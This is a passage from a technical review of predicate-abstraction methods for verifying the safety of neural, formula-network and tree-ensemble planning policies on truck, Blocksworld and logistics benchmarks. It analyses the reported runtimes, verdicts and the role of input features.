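The final predicate sets were only slightly larger for the policies that read costs than for those that ignored them (26 to 29 predicates against 19 or 20 with four blocks, in the single runs). In the repeated runs, however, 52 to 63 percent of the predicates for the policies that read costs came from rounds that dealt with the network's decisions, against 30 to 53 percent for the policies that ignored costs. This makes sense because a network that reads the costs may do several different things within a group of states that fixes the blocks but not the costs, and the verifier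 then has to follow them all or split the group.

So removing inputs that are irrelevant to safety can make a proof take much less computation. The specification's vocabulary explains only part of this reduction, since the remaining inputs were still raw numbers and the experimenters chose by hand what to leave out. Removing the costs from the inputs also left the policy unable to avoid high-cost moves.

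### Looking for the network's own thresholds

When the loop splits a group between two states, it adds a predicate for every variable on which they differ, though the network's decision may depend on only one or two of these. The workshop paper tried a more selective method. The program starts from the state in which the network takes the action and moves variables part of the way towards their values in the other state. A solver checks which of them can change, separately or together, without changing the network's choice. The program then looks for the smallest shift at which some variables do affect the choice, and splits only on those.

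This reduced the number of predicates added per split, as intended, but had little benefit overall. On the 8-puzzle with 32 neurons per layer, the loop needed more splits and more predicates for transitions. The number of rounds rose from 72 to 88 on average, and the final set had 128 predicates instead of 126. No variant was clearly the best across the benchmarks. On 9 of the 16 problems solved by at least one variant, all variants performed within the same order of magnitude, including one that picked variables and thresholds at random. Vinzent and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suspect that their benchmarks are too small to show a difference.

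### Actions that are not applicable

A run stops when the network picks an action whose guard is false, so a policy can be safe merely because it gets stuck. The usual remedy is applicability filtering, which lets the policy choose only actions whose guards are true. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) added this filter to the method and checked the same networks with and without it. One 8-puzzle policy was safe without the filter but unsafe with it.

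Filtering brings the guards of all the other actions into the query, because the selected action then has to outscore only the applicable actions rather than all of them. For each rival, the condition becomes "the selected action scores higher, or the rival is not applicable". If a rival action comes in eight variants with three conditions each, it is inapplicable when each of its variants has at least one failed condition. Written as a single list of alternatives, that makes 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid this by writing a separate short clause for each variant, and they drop conditions that the abstract state already settles.

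With these and two smaller improvements, the time for the smallest four-block policy fell from 8,550 seconds to 17, compared with 5 without the filter. The filter was still slow on larger problems. One six-block policy took 22,756 seconds with it and 98 without, and the verifier finished four fewer Blocksworld problems with the filter than without it. The same study also redefined safety so that a run ends at the goal, which changed no verdicts and added little time.

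### When policy and verifier share their predicates

The following argument is not in these papers, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose the policy reads only a set of predicates Q, and the verifier's set P contains all of Q. Two states in the same abstract state agree on every predicate in P, and therefore on every predicate in Q. The policy receives the same input in both, so its decision is constant on each abstract state.

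The verifier therefore no longer needs a solver to analyze the network, because it can feed the abstract state's truth values into the network once and read off the action. It then needs only the ordinary query, which doesn't involve the network, to find where that action can lead. The policy's decisions also can't make a path spurious, since that would require the policy to act differently in two states in the same group.

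(There is a wrinkle in the 2023 program, which tests whether a real run can follow the same sequence of actions, not whether it passes through the same groups. It could still report that the policy disagrees, but only after the run has left the abstract path, and then the transitions are to blame.)

With applicability filtering, the verifier's predicate set P must also contain the guards. Suppose the truck policy ranks picking up above driving on, and no predicate records whether location 4 has any packages. Two states with the truck at location 4 may then give the policy the same inputs and scores, yet it picks up a package in one and drives on in the other, because the filter removes the pick-up action only in the state without packages. Once P contains the parts of every guard, all states in a group have the same applicable actions, so the policy makes the same choice in each of them.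 The formula networks of Putrich and colleagues can already take the guards as inputs, so for them this requirement adds no predicates. The argument also applies to the tree ensembles in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, provided they read only predicates.

The other spurious paths remain, and the number of groups can still grow to 2^|P|. Both problems depend on which predicates the policy takes as input. In the truck example, the specification features are the ten positions, load ≥ 1, load ≥ 2, "at least one package here" for each of the ten locations, and "all fifteen at location 10". These 23 predicates allow 2²³ combinations, about 8.4 million, but only 30,700 can occur with fifteen packages, compared with almost 33 million concrete states. With these predicates, the verifier can prove the previous section's safe truck policy safe without any refinement.

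If the policy reads the 186 one-hot inputs instead, its decision is still constant on every group, but each group is a single state, so the verifier must again enumerate all 33 million. Using the same predicates for the policy's inputs and the abstraction therefore helps only if they produce few groups. Any other list that produced as few groups would remove the network from the queries just as well, but the specification's predicates also put the group boundaries where the truck's safety proof needs them.

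In the braking car example, a policy that reads only whether the car has collided takes the same action throughout each group. But the group "not yet collided" contains cars at every distance and speed, so the verifier finds an abstract path to a crash even when the real car would stop in time. Refinement would have to work backwards from the collision. Since the method accepts only linear constraints, it can't use d ≥ v²/2a as a single predicate and would need separate thresholds for different speeds.

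Sharing predicates can also make verification harder when the policy reads many of them. The refinement loop adds a predicate only after a failed proof, and it verified the four-block policies with fewer than 30. If a policy read 200 predicates, the verifier would have to start with all 200, well above the 80 or so at which the loop began to have difficulty. Each query would take less computation, though, if the policy had no raw inputs. The verifier could instead add the policy's inputs only when needed, accepting some spurious paths caused by the policy until then.

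None of the experiments described here tests the argument directly, because all the networks take raw variables as input. The closest case is the eight-block task of 2022, in which the policies ignore the costs. When the predicate set contained every threshold except those on costs, the policy's decision was constant on each group and runtime was lowest. But runtime was also lowest at the corresponding point for the study's six-block policies, which did take the costs as input, so a constant decision can't be the whole explanation for the low runtime.

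### From possible failures to likely ones

So far, a policy has counted as unsafe if any failure is possible, however improbable. Nearly every policy would fail that test for a robot that occasionally drops a block. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) instead check whether the probability of failure can exceed a given limit from any start state. Their program can also narrow the probability to an interval by varying the limit.

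A counterexample is now a set of abstract paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, which creates new ways for it to be spurious. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and two paths have a probability of 6 percent each. Together they exceed the limit, and both may be real. But if one starts with a truck carrying three packages and the other with an empty truck, no single start state has a failure probability above 6 percent. The verifier then adds predicates that separate the start states. As before, the cause may lie in the model's transitions or in the network's decisions, so there are four kinds of spurious counterexample in all.

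The program narrowed the failure probability to within five percentage points on 16 of 32 problems, while five general probabilistic model checkers solved one problem between them. For one four-block policy, it took about two hours to place the probability between 17 and 19 percent. The failure probability was at least 95 percent in 10 of the 16 cases, on benchmarks that Vinzent and colleagues had modified so that chance events could cause failures. The program ran out of time or memory on 9 of the 13 problems whose policies used applicability filtering, compared with 7 of the 19 without it.

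The argument about shared predicates also applies here. If the policy's decision is constant on each abstract state, any set of paths that the model allows from one start state is also a set the policy can follow from there, so both policy-caused kinds of spurious counterexample disappear. That would help most on the truck problems, where the program spent almost all of its counterexample analysis checking the network's decisions. It would help less on the eight problems where the set of paths grew beyond 10,000, because the program has to collect those paths before it checks the network.

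## Formula networks that take guards and goal conditions as inputs

All the networks in the previous section take raw numbers as inputs. In August 2026, Putrich and colleagues published a fairly direct test of using specification features instead. They trained one kind of policy on one-hot inputs and again on specification features, then ran policy predicate abstraction on both versions.

Their policies are formula neural networks, in which each hidden neuron is a logical formula instead of a weighted sum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* to classify data with rules people can read.

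### From a guard to a score

Seventeen of the 26 benchmarks involve a truck on a line of locations. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, describe a truck that changes its speed by one unit at a time and can load or unload only at speed 0. It fails if it drives past either end of the line. On a line with ten locations, the guard for picking up a package at location 4 might look like this (the example is made up):

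position = 4 and speed = 0 and packages at 4 ≥ 1

Putrich and colleagues split every guard, the goal condition and the failure condition at each "and" and "or", and use the parts as features. The guard above gives three features. The guard for dropping a package at location 4 might be position = 4, speed = 0 and load ≥ 1, which adds only load ≥ 1 because the first guard already gives the other two. The failure condition, position ≤ 0 or position ≥ 11, adds two more, making six features from the two guards and the failure condition. A feature can also compare two variables, such as x = y + 1.

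The first layer of the network computes the truth values of the features. The second has 128, 256 or 512 neurons, half of them AND neurons and half OR neurons, and training determines which inputs each neuron uses. An AND neuron is true if all its inputs are true, and an OR neuron is true if at least one is. The last layer gives each action a a score:

score(a) = b(a) + W(a,1)·φ₁ + W(a,2)·φ₂ + ...

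Here φ₁ is 1 if the first neuron's formula is true and 0 otherwise, W(a,1) is that formula's weight for action a, and b(a) is a constant. The policy takes the applicable action with the highest score.

Suppose a network has two neurons. Neuron A is the pick-up guard above, and neuron B is "load ≥ 1 or position ≥ 11". The score for picking up is 0.5 + 2A − B, and the score for dropping is 0.2 + B. When the truck is at location 4 with two packages aboard and one waiting, both neurons are true. Picking up then scores 1.5 and dropping scores 1.2, so the truck picks up the package. If no package is waiting, A is false and picking up is inapplicable, so the truck drops a package instead. Neither kind of neuron can negate an input, but a negative weight in the last layer, like the one on B, partly compensates for this.

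### Learning from a teacher

Gradient descent makes small changes, but a neuron either uses an input or doesn't, and that choice can't be changed slightly. Wang and colleagues therefore give every possible connection a weight between 0 and 1 and treat the connection as present if its weight is above 0.5. The network computes its output with exact true-or-false formulas, but the training program uses a smooth substitute for them to calculate changes to the weights.

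In the simplest substitute, the value of an AND neuron is the product of 1 − w(1 − h) over all inputs, where h is the input's value and w its weight. An input with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. A false input with weight 0.4 contributes 0.6, and the gradient shows that lowering the weight would raise the neuron's value. However, long products shrink towards zero, and the gradient shrinks with them. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.09 for 23 inputs and about three billionths for 186. Wang and colleagues replaced the product with functions that fall more slowly, so that networks with many inputs can still learn.

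The formula networks were trained to imitate ordinary neural networks that had learned by Q-learning. Putrich and colleagues ran each of these teachers, recorded the states it visited and its outputs there, and trained the students in two ways. Classification students learn to predict the action the teacher chose, while regression students learn to reproduce the teacher's value estimate for every action. Near the end of the line, a classification student learns only that the teacher brakes, while a regression student also learns how much worse it would be to drive on. Putrich and colleagues think this is why regression preserves safety better when the teacher is safe. But formula networks can reproduce the teachers' values only to a limited extent, and on some benchmarks the regression students reach the goal much less often.

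The teachers came with the benchmarks. Jain and colleagues had assembled these to test policies for faults, so when they trained new policies, they kept the best-performing unsafe one. Putrich and colleagues retrained the teachers that performed poorly and chose the replacements by average reward, but two of the 26 teachers still never reached the goal in simulation.

### Results on 26 benchmarks

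The benchmarks include the 17 truck problems, four Blocksworld problems, three problems based on a logistics problem at Airbus, and two from another transport domain. Putrich and colleagues tried three widths and two learning rates for each combination of benchmark, encoding and type of training, always with one layer of formulas. They limited the verifier to 24 hours and 16 gigabytes of memory for each policy.

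The table gives averages and counts over the 26 benchmarks. For every row except the teachers', Putrich and colleagues picked one network per benchmark by its verification outcome, preferring "safe" to "unsafe" and "unsafe" to a timeout. They broke ties by goal rate, then by failure rate and width. A literal is one use of an input in a formula, so "load ≥ 1 or position ≥ 11" has two literals.

| Policy | Training | Literals per rule | Runs reaching the goal | Runs failing | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Timed out |
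|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | Q-learning | – | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| One-hot inputs | Classification | 47 | 81% | 6% | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| Specification features | Classification | 6 | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| One-hot inputs | Regression | 65 | 52% | 18% | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Specification features | Regression | 8 | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

By these averages, rules were about eight times shorter with specification features, but Putrich and colleagues give a factor of about 5 in their text. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even the least favorable unrounded values would give a factor above 7. Putrich and colleagues don't explain their calculation, but they may have averaged the ratios of the individual benchmarks, which would give less weight to the benchmarks with the longest rules.

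A network's size also depends on its number of rules, and Putrich and colleagues don't report the widths of the selected networks. But if each neuron counts as one rule, the feature networks are smaller overall even in the case least favorable to them, where every selected one-hot network had the minimum of 128 neurons and every feature network had the maximum of 512. The classification networks would then average about 6,000 literals with one-hot inputs and 3,100 with features, and the regression networks about 8,300 and 4,100.

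The smaller networks also performed slightly better on average. The goal rate rose from 81 to 82 percent with classification training and from 52 to 57 percent with regression training, and the failure rate fell in both cases. A one-point difference may well be noise, but the averages show no sign that the features left out information the policies needed.

### Why most of the new verdicts are "unsafe"

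Specification features reduced the number of timeouts by 5 with classification training and by 11 with regression training. When Putrich and colleagues allowed either encoding to be selected, the verifier decided 12 benchmarks with classification and 16 with regression, the same numbers as with specification features alone. With the feature networks, it must therefore have decided every benchmark that it decided with the one-hot networks.

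Most of the new verdicts are refutations ("unsafe"). Safety proofs rose only from 0 to 1 for classification and from 2 to 4 for regression, so at least 4 of the 5 new classification verdicts and at least 9 of the 11 new regression verdicts are refutations.

Simulation can often show that a policy is unsafe without a verifier. In simulation, 19 of the 26 teachers failed at least once, including 18 of the 21 on which the verifier timed out, so simulation and verification together leave only three teachers undecided. Putrich and colleagues also simulated the formula networks this way, but they don't report how many of the networks in the "unsafe" column had already failed in simulation. If all of them had, a user would have learned nothing new from the extra refutations about whether those policies were safe.

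Putrich and colleagues acknowledge that many of the teachers are easy to refute by other means, but they argue that the speed advantage is consistent and that the two largest improvements were on formula networks that the verifier proved safe. Simulation couldn't have produced either proof. Verification took 35 seconds for one network, compared with 1,523 for its teacher, and 43 seconds for the other, compared with 22,528.

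The small number of proofs may also be due more to the teachers than to the inputs. Nineteen of the 26 teachers failed in simulation, so at most seven are safe, and a student that closely imitates an unsafe teacher will usually be unsafe too. With mostly safe teachers, the verifier might have produced many more proofs, or it might have timed out more often, because a proof has to cover every reachable group of states while a refutation needs only one bad run.

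The one clear exception was a transport problem, where the verifier proved a regression student safe although its teacher was unsafe. But the verifier proved formula networks safe on only four benchmarks, the same number as for the teachers. Since the transport problem is one of those four, there must be at least one benchmark where the verifier proved the teacher safe but none of its students.

A user of these policies would probably not prefer one proved unsafe to one whose verification timed out. Putrich and colleagues also report a selection that better fits such a user's interests. It considers all the formula networks and ranks them by safety first, then by high goal rate and low failure rate. It gives 4 safe policies, 7 unsafe ones and 15 timeouts, with a goal rate of 82 percent and a failure rate of 5 percent. These policies perform about as well as the teachers, and no more of them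 are proved safe, but the safety proofs can finish much sooner.

Some of the four policies that the verifier proved safe may also deliver very little. Putrich and colleagues don't report goal rates for these policies, but on one icy two-way line, the best regression student reached the goal in only 23 percent of runs, compared with 93 percent for the teacher. There was no visible increase in failures, so the student's truck must usually have driven back and forth or stood still.

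Some benchmarks may have no policy that is both safe and useful. In some versions of the truck problem, braking can fail, and the verifier counts any possible sequence of failures, however unlikely. In 86 percent of the failing runs they analyzed, Jain and colleagues found at least one avoidable mistake, meaning a decision that took the system from a state where safety was still possible to one where it wasn't, so the policies were usually at fault. But their analysis also counts a truck that never delivers anything as safe, so they didn't establish that the truck could have delivered its packages safely.

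In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) test scaled-up versions of these benchmarks and almost always determine within a second whether a state has any safe policy. They check one state at a time, whereas the verifier has to cover all start states.

Policies with the same verdict can also differ greatly in risk. Eight of the 19 teachers that failed in simulation did so in less than 1 percent of runs, while another failed in 48 percent. The probabilistic method of Vinzent and colleagues could distinguish such policies, but Putrich and colleagues used the version that gives only a yes-or-no answer.

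### Fewer inputs or better ones

The one-hot and feature networks use the same architecture, solver, teachers and selection rule, so the difference in inputs is a reasonable explanation for the reduction in timeouts. It is much less clear which property of the inputs caused it.

The simplest explanation for the shorter rules is that there were fewer specification features than one-hot inputs. Putrich and colleagues don't report how many features each benchmark had. The bridge example has 186 one-hot inputs and 23 specification features. If every neuron used a random quarter of its inputs, the average rule would have about 47 literals with one-hot inputs and 6 with specification features, the same as in the table. The match is a coincidence, since the bridge problem isn't among the 26 benchmarks, but it shows that having fewer inputs can by itself make rules about eight times shorter.

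Using fewer inputs could also make verification faster, regardless of where the inputs come from. Fixing the truth values of a formula network's inputs determines the value of every neuron and score, so with fewer inputs the solver has fewer combinations to consider. Schmalz and Jain mention instances with up to 80 whole-number variables bounded by 70, which could mean more than 5,000 inputs with one-hot encoding.

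The original architecture's inputs don't come from the specification, so they can serve as a control. For each numerical variable, Wang and colleagues draw 5, 10 or 50 lower bounds and as many upper bounds at random, and the network learns which to use. Putrich and colleagues adapted this code but replaced the random bounds with the two encodings. Testing networks with as many random bounds as there are features would show whether the specification matters or only the number of inputs and the use of thresholds.

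Having only one layer of formulas also puts one-hot inputs at a disadvantage. To express "position = 9 and load ≥ 2", a network with specification features needs one AND neuron with two literals. With one-hot inputs, an OR neuron with fourteen literals can express load ≥ 2, but combining that result with position = 9 would take a second layer of formulas. Without one, the network needs fourteen AND neurons, one for each load of at least 2, or has to approximate the combination by adding up weights in the last layer.

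Wang and colleagues used up to four layers and show how much nesting can shorten a formula. A formula of the form "(a or b) and (c or d) and ..." with ten pairs has 20 literals. Rewritten as an OR of ten-literal ANDs, it has 10,240. Specification features may therefore have partly substituted for an extra layer, and deeper one-hot networks might have narrowed the gap.

Rule length also depends on training choices unrelated to the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues shorten rules by penalizing large weights and describe ways to remove neurons that do nothing. One-hot inputs can easily produce such neurons, since "load = 2 and load = 3" is never true. On a problem with twelve variables, any AND rule with more than twelve one-hot literals is always false. Putrich and colleagues don't state whether they removed these rules before counting. If they didn't, the averages of 47 and 65 may include many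 literals that have no effect on the policy.

Putrich and colleagues use either all the features or none, so their results can't separate the effect of the guards from that of the goal and failure conditions. In the bridge example, 21 of the 23 features occur in guards. The other two, load ≥ 2 and "all fifteen at location 10", come only from the failure and goal conditions. If most of the gain comes from the guards, which describe how the system works, it should largely survive a change in the safety requirement. If the failure condition is essential, a new requirement may call for new inputs and retraining. Testing networks that take only guards, or only goal and failure conditions, would help settle this.

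Specification features could still help the verifier more than the same number of random thresholds, because refinement can add parts of the guards or the failure condition, which are also the policy's inputs. Each part added leaves the solver less of the network to analyze.

But Putrich and colleagues changed only the part of the query that describes the policy, so their program doesn't make full use of this overlap. Suppose a policy's decision depends on load ≥ 2, and the verifier has to separate a state with one package from a state with seven. The refinement rule of Vinzent and colleagues adds load < 7, which leaves loads of 1 and 6 in the same group, and the verifier may need several more rounds to reach the threshold of 2. A verifier designed for formula networks could check which of the policy's inputs differ between the two states and add load ≥ 2 immediately.

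### The comparison with the teachers

The students' advantage over their teachers is harder to interpret than the difference between the two encodings, because Putrich and colleagues checked the teachers with Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, and the formula networks with Z3, a general solver. The speedups therefore combine the effects of changing both the policy and the solver. The choice of solver probably didn't put the teachers at a disadvantage, since Vinzent and colleagues had found Marabou much faster than a general solver on such networks. The combined effect matters most to a user who only wants a quick answer, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup is due to the formulas.

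The students also had more chances, because each benchmark had one teacher but at least six candidate students for every encoding and type of training, and the table shows only the one with the best verdict. If each candidate had an independent 10 percent chance of finishing within 24 hours, at least one of six would finish on 47 percent of benchmarks, or about 12 of 26, which is the number of verdicts for classification students with specification features. The true rate for a single network could be much higher, since the chances vary by benchmark and the candidates aren't independent, but 12 verdicts don't mean that a typical feature network has a 12 in 26 chance of a verdict. Putrich and colleagues defend choosing a network for each benchmark because a user would keep the policy for a long time. That is fair, though the user also has to spend time on the failed attempts.

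### What the features may leave out

Putrich and colleagues don't measure how often a teacher acts differently in states with identical specification features. Suppose the recorded runs contain 100 visits to states that share the same features, and the teacher brakes on 70 of them and drives on in the other 30. Any student with those features must then disagree with the teacher on at least 30 visits. Adding up these minimums over every group of states with identical features would show how much of a student's error comes from the features and how much from training.

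Without this number, the good average goal rates have more than one explanation. The features may preserve every distinction that mattered to the teachers. Or they may hide some distinctions that the students didn't need, or even did better without, if the teachers' decisions were partly arbitrary. On the largest one-way line without random events, a classification student reached the goal about 20 percentage points more often than its teacher and failed about 20 points less often. But Putrich and colleagues chose that student from among those trained with either encoding, and don't report which encoding it used.

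Goal and failure rates can also miss teacher behavior that a student has not learned. Two of the four Blocksworld teachers take the cost of moves into account. A student with specification features cannot imitate this if no guard, goal condition or failure condition mentions the cost counters. It may make higher-cost moves but reach the goal just as often and fail just as rarely, so the table would not show the difference. The verifier could still check a property that involves the costs.

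Other researchers could fill several of these gaps without designing new benchmarks. They could count the features and measure the teachers' conflicting decisions using the models and trained policies in the archive published with *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (2025). Putrich and colleagues also give the address of a repository with their experiment code. Putrich lists designing verifiable policies and repairing them after safety violations as current research interests.

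## Tree ensembles and constraints the solver cannot read

A formula network can take a comparison such as x = y + 1 as a single input because Z3, the solver that checks it, accepts such comparisons. Solvers built for one kind of policy are often much faster, but they accept fewer kinds of constraint. With such a solver, a predicate can make the proof larger even when it simplifies the policy by making it smaller. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended policy predicate abstraction to policies made of decision trees in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024).

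### How the solver searches an ensemble

Their policies are ensembles of 5 to 30 trees. Each test in a tree compares one state variable with a threshold, such as load < 2, and each leaf holds a score for every action. The policy adds up the scores from all the trees and takes the action with the highest total.

The solver is Veritas, introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021). Many earlier tools could handle only two classes, and *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) found that naively reducing a choice among several classes to two-way comparisons can give wrong results. A policy with more than two actions therefore needs a solver that handles several classes correctly.

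Suppose we want to know whether the truck ever drives forward from location 9 with two or more packages aboard. Veritas starts with a box, which is a range for each variable. Here the position is 9, the load is 2 to 15, and there can be any number of packages elsewhere. Veritas narrows the box until only one leaf of each tree overlaps it. Every state in the box then has the same totals, so one comparison shows whether the truck drives forward there. The search can still take a very long time. Ten trees with sixteen leaves each have up to 1.1 trillion combinations of leaves, although most are impossible because the leaves' boxes don't overlap. *OC-space*, a 2026 paper on verifying such ensembles, describes the problem as NP-hard.

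### A tree for every violation

Veritas accepts only boxes as conditions. "Position = 9 and load ≥ 2" is a box, but y − x = 3 isn't, because the permitted values of y depend on x. Policy predicate abstraction needs constraints that relate variables to each other, even when every predicate concerns a single variable, because its queries describe both the current state and the next one. For example, driving forward adds the constraint "new position = old position + 1".

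Jain, Cascioli and colleagues get around the restriction by adding one tree to the ensemble for each assignment of values that violates the constraint. If the state matches that assignment, the tree subtracts a large penalty from the score of the action in question. Otherwise it leaves the score unchanged. For example, if all scores lie between −20 and 30, a penalty of 50 lowers the action's score to −20 or less, so it can't be higher than any other action's score.

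For y − x = 3, with x and y from 1 to 10, seven of the hundred pairs satisfy the constraint, from (1, 4) to (7, 10). Each of the other 93 needs its own tree. The tree for x = 1 and y = 3 applies its penalty only if x ≥ 1, x < 2, y ≥ 3 and y < 4. With values from 1 to 100, the same constraint needs 9,903 trees. With a third variable and values from 1 to 10, the constraint z − y − x = 3 has 979 violating assignments out of 1,000. In general, r variables with n values each have nʳ combinations, so the number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to the study, this is acceptable because constraints in policy predicate abstraction usually involve few variables.

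One tree with 21 leaves can replace the 93 trees that list single assignments. It first finds the value of x and then checks whether y is too low, right or too high. With values up to 100, it would need 291 leaves, replacing 9,903 trees, but the number of leaves still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

For real-valued variables, nobody can list all the violations, so Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use the thresholds already in the policy's trees. If the trees split x at 1.3 and y at 2.4, the constraint y − x = 1 rules out the combination x < 1.3 and y ≥ 2.4, and one penalty tree covers that whole region. The number of regions to check therefore depends on the policy, and each constraint requires more checks when the ensemble has more thresholds.

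The solver still cannot handle nonlinear constraints. In one benchmark, the distance readings of a small robot, the Turtlebot, change nonlinearly as it moves, so the model replaces each exact sensor update with a range of possible readings. As with abstract states, a safety proof for this model also holds for the exact updates, but a failure may be a false alarm.

### A small policy with a large query

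With Veritas, much of the saving from a comparison between variables can disappear. The following calculation is original to this report because none of the study's policies take predicates as inputs.

In the earlier grid example, with x and y from 1 to 10, the input x ≥ y reduced the tree from 19 leaves to two. To use the two-leaf tree with Veritas, an engineer has to turn the predicate into an extra variable f, which should be 1 when x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. Veritas would let f take either value, so penalty trees have to rule out the wrong one. This takes a hundred extra trees, one for each pair of x and y, while the 19-leaf tree needs none. The more compact method would need one tree with 38 leaves, twice as many as the tree that the predicate was meant to replace. The predicate can be worth adding if many trees in the ensemble use it, because they can all share the same link between f,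 x and y.

Bounds on a single variable don't have this drawback. All 23 specification features of the truck example are boxes, and an ordinary tree can already test each of them. Giving a tree ensemble these features instead of the raw variables would only limit its choice of thresholds.

### Alternatives among guards

Applicability filtering adds conditions with many alternatives, one for each guard of an action. In a single tree, these alternatives can multiply much as they did in Vinzent and Hoffmann's neural version. If an action has ten guards of two unrelated conditions each, every guard can fail in two ways (the first condition is false, or the first is true and the second false). The tests for the tenth guard may then appear 2⁹ = 512 times, once for each combination of failures in the first nine.

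Jain, Cascioli and colleagues avoid the repetition with auxiliary variables, extra inputs that each mark a constraint as true (0) or leave it unmarked (1). The penalty trees for a constraint apply only when its marker is 0, so marking a false constraint as true brings a penalty. Another tree applies a penalty if none of the alternatives is marked. The solver can therefore avoid every penalty only if at least one alternative is true. A guard with several conditions can have its own marker, linked to the markers of its parts.

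To filter out inapplicable actions, the verifier attaches trees of this sort to the scores of the competing actions. Here the markers must also be 0 whenever their constraints are true, because otherwise the solver could leave them all at 1 and wrongly rule out an applicable competitor. If every action were penalized, the penalties would cancel out and an action could win when it shouldn't. The study therefore adds a dummy action that is always applicable, changes nothing and has the lowest score possible without a penalty.

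Z3 and Gurobi, a solver for optimisation problems, accept linear constraints without extra trees. Veritas was still at least ten times faster than both on all the study's benchmarks except the smallest Blocksworld problems, where Gurobi was competitive.

### One extra input for the truck

The study also tested a version of Transport, the truck-and-bridge problem, with an additional state variable as input: the number of packages to the left of the truck. According to Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, this variable helps in training safe policies, both neural networks and tree ensembles. The far end of the bridge is on the right, so the variable probably helps because it shows whether any packages remain to be fetched.

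Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, report runtimes for the same ensembles and compare them with those of their own method. Their method stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, graphs of yes-or-no tests on the binary digits of the variables. These diagrams can represent linear constraints directly. The table gives times in seconds, without applicability filtering and with a limit of twelve hours and 4 gigabytes. "Boosted" and "forest" are two standard ways of training an ensemble, and the number after each is how many neurons per layer its neural teacher has.

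| Input | Ensemble | Trees | Depth limit | Verdict | Predicate abstraction with Veritas | Fastest version of symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boosted, 16 | 10 | 4 | Unsafe | 1,075 | 2 |
| Original | Forest, 16 | 20 | 15 | Safe | unfinished | 3,472 |
| With package count | Boosted, 16 | 5 | 4 | Safe | 11 | 3 |
| With package count | Forest, 16 | 10 | 4 | Safe | 8 | 2 |
| With package count | Boosted, 64 | 10 | 4 | Safe | 12 | 6 |
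| With package count | Forest, 64 | 5 | 8 | Safe | 12 | 2 |

With Veritas, the four policies that read the package count took 8 to 12 seconds to prove safe. Of the two that did not read it, one took about 18 minutes to refute, and the verifier never finished checking the other.

Smaller ensembles may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it. Two boosted ensembles both have ten trees and a depth limit of four, yet the one with the package count was about 90 times faster to check. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the count, because the verifier refuted one ensemble and proved the other safe, and their teachers were trained differently. Without the count, Q-learning produced no useful policy, so Jain, Cascioli and colleagues wrote a policy by hand, trained a network to imitate it, and then trained the trees to imitate the network. With the count, Q-learning produced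 the teachers directly. A fair test of the input would use the same training method for both versions.

The package count is also not a specification predicate. It is a number, and it doesn't occur in the original guards, goal condition or failure condition, so the comparison can't show whether taking inputs from the specification helps. The count is related to the goal, though, because if the truck is at location 10, carries nothing and has no packages to its left, it has delivered them all. The comparison does suggest that one well-chosen quantity can matter a great deal even when it adds no information, since the package count can be calculated from the truck's position and the counts at each location.

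The extra variable also has to be updated when the truck drives forward. The new count is the old count plus the number of packages at the location the truck leaves. This constraint has three variables, each from 0 to 15 in the fifteen-package example, and 3,960 of the 4,096 combinations violate it. A program that listed every violation would add 3,960 trees for a single action. The short runtimes suggest that listing them was either manageable or unnecessary, for example because the program substituted the sum for the new count.

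On Blocksworld, the policy with more inputs took longer to check. Two boosted ensembles for six blocks each have 20 trees and a depth limit of eight. Veritas took 3,153 seconds to check the one that takes the move costs as input and 58 seconds to check the one that does not. Vinzent and colleagues had found the same pattern with neural networks. On Transport, however, an additional input came with a faster proof, so the number of inputs is a poor predictor of proof time. It probably matters more whether an input makes the safe decisions simpler or makes them vary with more conditions.

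Jain, Cascioli and colleagues chose the package count by hand. They call automatic feature generation an important topic for future work, along with extending the verifier to handle the generated features. Extending the verifier may be harder, because a feature generator might not produce features that Veritas can handle efficiently.

### Trees compared with their neural teachers

The tree ensembles usually chose the same action as their teachers in nearly all states and matched their rewards and goal rates, though good imitation was sometimes difficult on the Airbus logistics problem. They were also faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude, in every case except a boosted ensemble for Transport without the package count. For several ensembles, the verifier finished a safety proof, sometimes within seconds, while the check of the teacher ran out of time after twelve hours.

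As with the formula networks of Putrich and colleagues, this comparison changes both the policy and the solver at once. In the results of Schubert and Höller, predicate abstraction with Veritas decided 26 of 30 tree ensembles and proved 25 of them safe, far more proofs than for the formula networks. The choice of teachers may explain much of the difference, because Jain, Cascioli and colleagues discarded any teacher or ensemble that failed in simulation. Imitation can also change a verdict. On the Turtlebot, trees that learned from an unsafe network were safe because they rotated at the last step instead of driving into the wall, which the study calls a coincidence.

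A trained tree ensemble distinguishes states only by the thresholds in its trees, so it can't tell apart two states that reach the same leaf in every tree. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues ran into this limit while repairing unsafe policies in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*. Their method finds decisions that make a failure possible and adjusts the scores in the leaves until the policy decides differently. If two indistinguishable states need different actions, no adjustment can work, so the method adds a tree that separates them. On every benchmark except the Airbus problem, it needed no new trees, because the existing thresholds were fine enough to correct all the faults it had found by changing only the scores.

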